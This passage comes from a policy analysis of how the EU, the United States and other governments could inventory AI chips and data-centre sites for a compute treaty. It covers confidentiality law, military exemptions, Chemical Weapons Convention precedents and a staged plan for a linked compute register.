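The Commission can change the reporting form by delegated act, which is fairly quick because Parliament and the Council only have to refrain from objecting. But it may not be able to add chips to the form this way, because under the EU's founding treaties a delegated act can supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law and must stay within the power that the law grants.

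A count of AI chips by model might meet this test. The European Commission could use it to work out how much computing a site does per kilowatt-hour, and its March 2026 draft lists indicators of IT equipment's energy performance among the options for a later review. Serial numbers, the chip owner's name and the links between clusters seem unlikely to help anyone rate sustainability. If the Commission said it needed chip counts to assess efficiency but really wanted them for a treaty, an operator could ask the EU courts to annul the act requiring them for misuse of powers, which means using a legal power for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

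A full chip inventory would therefore need legislation by Parliament and the Council. The current Energy Efficiency Directive took 26 months from the Commission's proposal in July 2021 to adoption in September 2023, while MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days for the first register. A law about computing would also suit the inventory better than a law about energy. The March draft mentions one candidate, a planned Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen Europe's computing capabilities. A single government could act sooner by passing a national law, as the Netherlands did when it required addresses or coordinates that the EU form omits.

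### Data that statistics offices hold

European statistical law has the explicit limit on purpose that the energy rules lack. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) governs European statistics. Its Article 20, as reproduced in *Chapter V Statistical Confidentiality* (2020), covers confidential data that authorities obtained exclusively to produce those statistics. They may use such data only for statistical purposes unless the company has unambiguously consented to another use. (Lawmakers have since amended the regulation, so an official would need to check the consolidated version of December 2024.)

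The confidentiality rules have a few narrow exceptions. Statistics offices may exchange confidential records with each other and with Eurostat, but only staff who work on statistics may see them. In exceptional cases, the offices may publish a result that could identify a company, for example if the company agrees. None of these exceptions covers a declaration that names sites for foreign inspectors.

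Article 20 covers only data collected exclusively for statistics. Operators file with the EU database for an energy scheme, so their filings do not fall under Article 20 merely because statisticians also use them. The 2024 regulation allows statisticians to reuse aggregated figures from the database, but a statistics office cannot give a treaty official the records it collected for its own statistics.

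In Ireland, whether meter data may lawfully be used for a treaty can depend on which copy an official requests. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) may use its copy only for statistics. But the grid company still has the original readings, and the Irish parliament could require the company to supply them for a treaty without affecting the CSO's promise of confidentiality.

### Two sets of rules for American surveys

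The EIA conducts each survey under one of two confidentiality regimes. Under the ordinary one, it withholds trade secrets from the public, but the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires it to give company-level answers to other federal agencies that request them for official use. Those agencies may use the answers for regulation or law enforcement. If the planned survey of data centers fell under the ordinary regime, the State Department could request and obtain a list of sites.

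Under the other regime, the EIA promises companies that it will use their answers only for statistics. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, makes that promise binding. Anyone who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer for another purpose without the company's informed consent risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A clause specific to energy statistics overrides the sharing duty in the 1974 act.

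The EIA's proposal of November 2026 relies on CIPSEA, a confidentiality law, so treaty officials would not get the 1,400 individual answers. The EIA can let outsiders work with such records as its "agents", but the same limit applies to them. A State Department employee who became an agent could calculate totals but could not identify individual sites for a declaration.

The EIA's totals could still expose an incomplete declaration. Suppose the United States submits what it says is a full list of its data centers above one megawatt, with a combined IT capacity of 30 gigawatts, but the EIA's survey gives a total of 32 gigawatts for data centers of that size. The missing two gigawatts could power almost 1.6 million H100s. Treaty partners would know something was wrong, but the EIA could not tell them which sites were missing.

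The EIA could choose the ordinary regime instead before it finalises the survey, but it could not later apply that regime to answers companies had already given under the stricter promise. The utility survey that the December 2026 energy bill would extend is more open, because the EIA normally publishes each utility's answers. Those answers would show each utility's total electricity sales to data centers, which identifies a site only if the utility has just one data-center customer.

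### Military sites

Infocom reports that the adopted rating regulation exempts data centers that serve only a member state's defense and civil protection. Article 12(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) already contained this exemption. The European Commission's March draft adds that it applies regardless of which member state the data center is in, so a data center in Lithuania that works only for the German army would not have to report in either country.

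The directive's defense exemption depends on a site's purpose, not its owner. A private company that builds a 100-megawatt cluster exclusively for a defense ministry does not have to file, but a commercial data center that rents a few racks to the army presumably does. The directive is not quite clear on this, because it exempts sites "used for" defense as well as those that serve it exclusively, and an operator could argue that "used for" includes partial use.

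Exempt sites are the ones a rival state would most want to know about. Their operators do not have to report that the exemption applies, so the database contains neither the number of such sites nor their combined power. If a treaty partner notices a large building that is missing from the database, the government can reply that it is military, and nobody can use the database to check this. A state that wanted to break a limit on training could move the work to an exempt site.

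The security argument for the exemption is still serious. A filing shows roughly where a site is, how much power it needs and how much spare capacity its electrical supply and cooling have. An enemy with a complete set of filings could pick out the military sites with the least spare equipment, where damage to one component would do the most harm. Yearly figures would also show whether an army's computing was growing. A central database that officials in Brussels can read is an attractive target for spies. Leaving these sites out does little harm to an energy-efficiency scheme, but it could remove most of the value of a treaty meant to reassure rivals.

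Nuclear safeguards offer a possible compromise. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, but it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. A compute treaty could likewise let states withhold the locations of military sites if they declared the total number of chips there by model. If trade records showed that a state had 500,000 AI chips, and it declared 420,000 at civilian sites and 80,000 at military ones, the declared total would match the records. Its treaty partners would still have to trust the state about how it used the 80,000 military chips.

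### What may go abroad

The articles of the 2024 regulation do not provide for passing site records to a foreign government or an international body. How much the law would have to change depends on what the treaty body would receive.

Using national totals requires no legal change in most countries because the totals are already public. Countries with very few data centers are an exception because their totals can reveal data about individual sites. Malta had a single filing in the first round, so its national total would be that site's record. In a country with two sites run by competitors, one operator could subtract its own 18 megawatts from a total of 30 and learn that the other has 12.

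Deleting company names from a list of sites does not make the list lawful to share. The EU's duty of confidentiality covers all information about an individual data center, even if the center is not named. CIPSEA protects a survey response if a reader could reasonably infer who gave it. A row that reads "40 megawatts, opened March 2024" next to the name of a small town would identify the sample site to anyone who follows the local news.

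The EU labels would avoid part of this problem, because anyone, including a foreign government, could download them. If the final label matches the March draft, a list compiled from them would contain more company data than the compromise version, because it would name each site and its operator, but it would be less precise about location and power.

Using full site records for a treaty would require new law in both the United States and the EU. In the EU, the legal position also depends on who signs the treaty. If only the member states sign, the treaty does not override the Commission's regulation, and a government that handed over the filings would probably violate EU law. If the EU itself becomes a party, the treaty binds its institutions and takes precedence over ordinary EU legislation. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Operators file accounts of their nuclear material with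 the Commission, which reports to the IAEA under a 1973 agreement that the European Atomic Energy Community signed with member states.

A government could also collect the same facts again under a national law written for the treaty. The EU's duty of confidentiality covers what operators submit to the database. It probably does not cover the same figures when operators report them separately, since Dutch law already requires operators to publish their installed power.

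The United States has a model in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Under that act, companies report on certain chemicals to the government. The act protects their confidential information from public requests but lets the government share it with the convention's international organisation and other member states. Under a similar act for AI chips, companies would file separate reports, which would leave the EIA's promises intact.

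| Output | EU energy database | European statistics | EIA survey under CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | No change; very small countries need care | No change if no company is identifiable | No change if no company is identifiable |
| Site list without company data | Not allowed under the 2024 rules; labels would make a rough list public, with names | Consent or new legislation | Consent or an act of Congress, unless nobody could infer the company |
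| Full site records | New EU legislation or an agreement that the EU joins; or a separate national filing | Consent or new legislation | Consent or an act of Congress; a separate filing would be cleaner |

The table includes consent because the law allows it, but relying on it would produce a poor declaration. Hardly any developers in the Texas audit were open to having their data published. More might agree to a confidential transfer, but a company with undeclared chips would be the least likely to agree.

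### Whether companies would answer less honestly

Statisticians have long feared that companies will stop answering honestly if other officials can use their answers. In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms for a competition inquiry. Congress reversed the result the following year by protecting the copies too. This shows that lawmakers took the fear seriously, but not how many companies would have changed their answers.

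The European evidence on whether publication discourages reporting is weak. Schmidt and Joyner cite sources they describe as close to the matter, who say the Commission believes operators might stop reporting if each site's data became public. But even when the data were secret, only about a third of eligible data centers filed. Response rates were higher in Germany and the Netherlands, whose national rules provide for some publication, but this may be because they started early. Dutch filings are missing some energy figures, but this proves little because the official instructions allowed the omissions.

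None of this tests the effect of a treaty, which would change companies' incentives more than publication does. The owner in the earlier example has 12,000 H100s, which need 15,300 kilowatts. Under an energy law alone, it has little reason to report a lower figure. Under a treaty limit of 10,000 H100s, it has a reason to report 12,750 kilowatts or less. Hiding the excess chips this way would also remove at least 2,550 kilowatts from the energy statistics. The objection is therefore plausible even without good data to support it.

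The risk of losing companies' cooperation is greatest for surveys like the EIA's, because the agency depends on that cooperation and cannot hand a suspicious answer to an enforcement office. Reusing old answers would increase the risk, because companies gave them under a promise and would have little reason to believe another once it was broken. A mandatory register is less vulnerable if officials can compare the filings with meter readings and fine operators for false ones. In that case, the form should state from the start that the government may use the answers for a treaty, and the government should use only filings made after that notice for this purpose.

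## Amending the energy register, linking to it, or starting from chips

A government could keep track of which AI chips are on its territory in three ways. It could add questions about chips to the energy register. It could set up a separate compute register that uses the energy register's list of sites. Or it could keep a ledger of chips, recording each one from the factory onward, and use energy records only as a check.

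### What each design involves

Adding questions to the energy register would create the least work for companies. The operator of the colocation data center in the earlier examples would fill in one form by one deadline, and an official would find the site's power and chips in the same record. But the energy scheme's rules would then apply to the chips too. The duty to report would begin at 500 kilowatts, the operator would have to report hardware that belongs to its customers, and exclusively military sites would be exempt. Without new legislation, the European Commission could probably add only a count of chips by model.

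A separate compute register would need its own law. Its drafters could set the threshold in chips instead of kilowatts, require the chips' owner to file, and state from the start that the government may use the data for a treaty. The energy register would supply each site's permanent code and the operator's contact details. Owners could report their chips every quarter, and officials would need to compare only the year-end inventory with the energy report, which arrives in May. The drawback is that the government would have to build and maintain a second system and issue codes for sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which have none.

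A chip ledger would extend the registry of chip transfers described earlier by having the final owner record which building houses each chip. If an owner could not produce a chip, officials would know it was missing, and energy records might help them decide where to look.

### The argument for following the chips

Scher and Thiergart make the most detailed case for starting from chips. They are considering an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, where the likely cheater is a well-funded state rather than a careless company.

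They argue first that such a state could hide its data centers. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that need 100,000 H100s. If developers can train one model across many sites, the state could split the chips among twenty data centers of 5,000 each. It could afford to do this even if the run cost 30 percent more. Each site would need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider that too little to reveal a secret data center.

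The largest AI sites are hard to hide because their buildings are so large, but these clusters would be below the ten megawatts or so at which satellite images seem to become useful. Newer hardware would make them even harder to spot, since eight Vera Rubin racks have about the same 8-bit computing speed as 5,000 H100s and need at most 1.84 megawatts. That is more than three times the EU's reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts, so an honest operator would still have to file there. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing speed would need less than 500 kilowatts within three years.

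Their second argument is that an AI agreement regulates chips, so searching data centers covers too much. In late 2024, when they wrote, AI used less than a fifth of data-center power. Opening every site above five megawatts to inspection would send inspectors to hundreds or thousands of buildings, most with few or no AI chips. Some of those buildings house governments' classified networks.

AI's share of data-center electricity has since risen to about a third, but the share of data centers that are AI sites can be much smaller. If a country has 100 ordinary data centers of two megawatts each and one AI site of 100 megawatts, AI uses a third of the power in one building out of 101. Most registered sites are therefore probably still irrelevant to a treaty, but inspectors would not have to visit them all. Each operator could state whether its building contains AI chips above the treaty limit,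 and inspectors would go there only if power figures or sales records cast doubt on the answer.

A chip ledger would not keep inspectors away from sensitive places either. If a government put AI chips in a classified facility, it would have to account for them there. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because doing so could make verification much harder.

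The third argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than twenty factories make the chips, so monitoring them could cover nearly all new production. This works only if the countries with the factories take part, and China is expanding its own production of AI chips. It also would not cover chips already sold. In the estimate cited earlier, about a million of those might remain untraced. If they were all H100s, they would be enough for about ten clusters at the threshold of the proposed American rule.

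Even when researchers can trace a chip, it is usually to a company, not a building. A large cloud company has data centers in many countries, and each country would have to declare the chips on its territory. A government therefore needs a list of sites even if it starts from chips. Energy registers already provide part of that list, but no worldwide chip ledger exists yet.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both data centers and chips. They add that monitoring data centers alone may be enough in less adversarial settings, such as domestic regulation. The design thus depends on who is likely to cheat. If the main risk is that companies neglect to file, a compute register linked to the energy register is a reasonable start. If the main risk is that a state hides a cluster, the treaty also needs a chip ledger, because neither register would list the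 building or the chips.

### How governments found chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, is the best-tested precedent. Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments have to find and declare privately owned plants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets declaration thresholds according to risk. For most chemicals on its second list, states must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year. For the third list, which contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, the threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year. States generally must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals, but they give only brief details and report production as a range. A compute treaty could similarly require a full inventory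 for a large cluster and a one-line entry for a few dozen chips.

The annex also defines a "plant site" as one or more plants in one place under one operational control, including the infrastructure they share. Under a similar definition, a campus run by one company would count as one site, a question the EU energy rules leave open.

Each state has to designate a national authority and declare its plants within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for that state. The convention lets each state decide how to find the plants. National authorities could start from the membership lists of chemical industry associations, business registers, environmental permits and customs records. These sources showed which companies to ask but rarely how much of a listed chemical a plant made, so the authorities depended on the companies for that information. American rules, for example, left each company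 to determine whether it had to file.

Many governments needed far more than thirty days. The United States ratified the convention just before it took effect, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the reporting rules at the end of 1999. American companies filed their first declarations in 2000, about three years after the treaty deadline. The delay came mostly from the legislation, as the main American chemical industry association had supported ratification and the plants were no secret.

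Other countries took longer. In March 2004, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* that many member states had still not submitted complete and accurate declarations. Fewer than 40 percent of member states had laws that let them prosecute people for activities the convention prohibits.

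Trade records helped less than one might expect. States declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals by country, so the treaty's secretariat, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can compare the two sides of each trade. The figures often disagreed, partly because governments counted shipments differently. Member states did not adopt common guidelines until 2008, and many of the most traded listed chemicals did not have separate international customs codes until 2017. AI chips have the advantage that two governments that disagree about a shipment of servers can compare serial numbers, which bulk chemicals do not have.

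These records offer little protection against a state that decides to hide something. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004 but kept part of its stock secret, and its new authorities declared the rest in 2011, after the old government fell. Libya hid weapons rather than a civilian plant, but a hidden AI cluster would pose the same problem, since a government that leaves a cluster out of its declaration can also leave out the records that point to it.

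The number of inspections is another constraint. States have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites to the OPCW, which carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year. If it visited every site equally often, it would inspect each one about once every twenty years, though in practice it visits riskier sites more often. A compute treaty with a limit of sixteen chips could easily cover more than 5,000 sites.

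The precedent favours a separate compute register over an amended energy form. Governments wrote reporting rules specifically for the convention and used existing records to find the companies that had to follow them. The precedent also suggests that a government should pass the necessary law before the treaty takes effect.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The most promising EU bill for this purpose is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed that June as COM(2026) 502. It is meant to triple Europe's data-center capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

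Under Article 15, the Commission would monitor the EU's available computing capacity, the demand for data-center capacity, and the gap between them. The article does not require operators to report their chips or governments to keep an inventory of them. Governments would mostly record plans. They would adopt national cloud and AI strategies and designate "acceleration zones", where data centers get permits faster. Where appropriate, they would also analyse the zones' energy needs and review the analysis at least every three years.

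The financial statement attached to the bill goes further, listing the indicators the European Commission would use to judge progress. These include each member state's installed computing capacity in megawatts of IT load, and total computing capacity, both general-purpose and "AI-optimised", also measured in FLOPs. A total in FLOPs would be close to what China publishes and would raise the same question about number formats.

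The energy database could supply the megawatts, but its figures can't be used to calculate AI computing speed. The European Commission would have to estimate that speed from sales or ask the companies. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 15 to make companies report how many AI chips of each model they have. This would serve the bill's purpose, because the EU can hardly tell whether it has tripled its capacity without knowing how much it has now. Serial numbers and links between sites would be harder to justify on those grounds, and using the data for a treaty would require a separate clause.

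The bill would also suit a linked register. It takes its definition of a data-center operator from the 2024 energy regulation, and governments that set sustainability requirements in acceleration zones would have to use indicators from the energy form. The European Commission plans to reuse existing data for its capacity monitoring where relevant, so that companies do not report the same facts twice.

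The bill is still at an early stage. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members leading Parliament's work on it presented their draft report on 11 November 2026. The draft is not yet Parliament's position. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the main changes concern common EU-wide interpretation, sustainability, and the use of cloud services by private companies in critical sectors. None of these changes would create a chip inventory.

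Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that the EU aims to adopt the law in the fourth quarter of 2027. As proposed, it would apply one year after entry into force, so companies would not have to report under an amended Article 15 before late 2028. Opposition could delay the law further. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. Foreign cloud companies might see a duty to list their chips as one more burden aimed at them.

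### Other pending laws

The planned minimum performance standards for data centers could support only an amended energy register. The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a study that began at the end of January 2026, will last about two years, and uses the first two rounds of energy filings. The Commission plans to propose the standards more than six months before the study is due to end.

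If the standards covered server efficiency, regulators would need to know what kind of chips a site has, but not who owns them. The standards would also give operators whose sites might fail a reason to report better figures than the true ones, so the EU would need the audits that its present scheme lacks. A treaty could benefit from those audits even if the energy form did not cover chips.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would help most in building a chip ledger, while Representative Beyer's reporting bill is closer to an energy register. Sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Germany, by contrast, plans to raise its energy threshold, so a German compute register would need its own, lower threshold.

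A European government that joined a treaty before late 2028 would probably have to pass a national law, as the Netherlands did for site locations.

### The order of work for a linked register

1. List the sites. Officials can begin before the treaty takes effect, because many of the records exist. They would start with the energy register, add data-center companies from the cybersecurity register and large customers from the grid companies, where the law allows it, and give every site a permanent code. The likeliest failure is that a large site is missing because it never filed an energy report. Officials should therefore begin with the largest grid connections and find out what each one supplies.

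2. Lower the threshold for AI hardware. The new law would require anyone with more than a set number of H100-equivalents to register, however little power the building uses. Under MIRI's limit, this could include a university department. The likeliest failure is that such owners do not know about the duty. The law could make sellers inform their customers and report each sale. It should also refer to a published list of chip models, since owners cannot be expected to work out what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States had to revise its own criteria for export controls after the first version.

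3. Send the chip form. Operators would first name their customers and the power each has contracted, and the owners of the chips would then file the inventories. Norway gave existing data-center operators about six months just to register, while MIRI's draft allows 120 days for the whole inventory. The likeliest failure is silence from colocation customers, especially where one company owns the chips and another leases them, and each assumes that the other will file. The law should make the owner responsible and require the company that leases the chips to name the owner.

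4. Reconcile the answers with energy filings and sales records. The likeliest failure is a flood of false alarms. The yearly averages in the EU energy form would make a recently expanded site seem to have more chips than it could power. The chip form should therefore ask for the installed power on the day of the inventory. Officials should then investigate the remaining discrepancies in order of how many chips each could conceal.

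5. Declare. The likeliest failure is that the government waits for a complete inventory and misses the deadline, as many did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would do better to file on time and attach a list of the sites it is still investigating. The treaty could allow corrections without penalty during the first year. Without such a list, a treaty partner that spots one of those sites in a satellite image may conclude that the government was hiding it.
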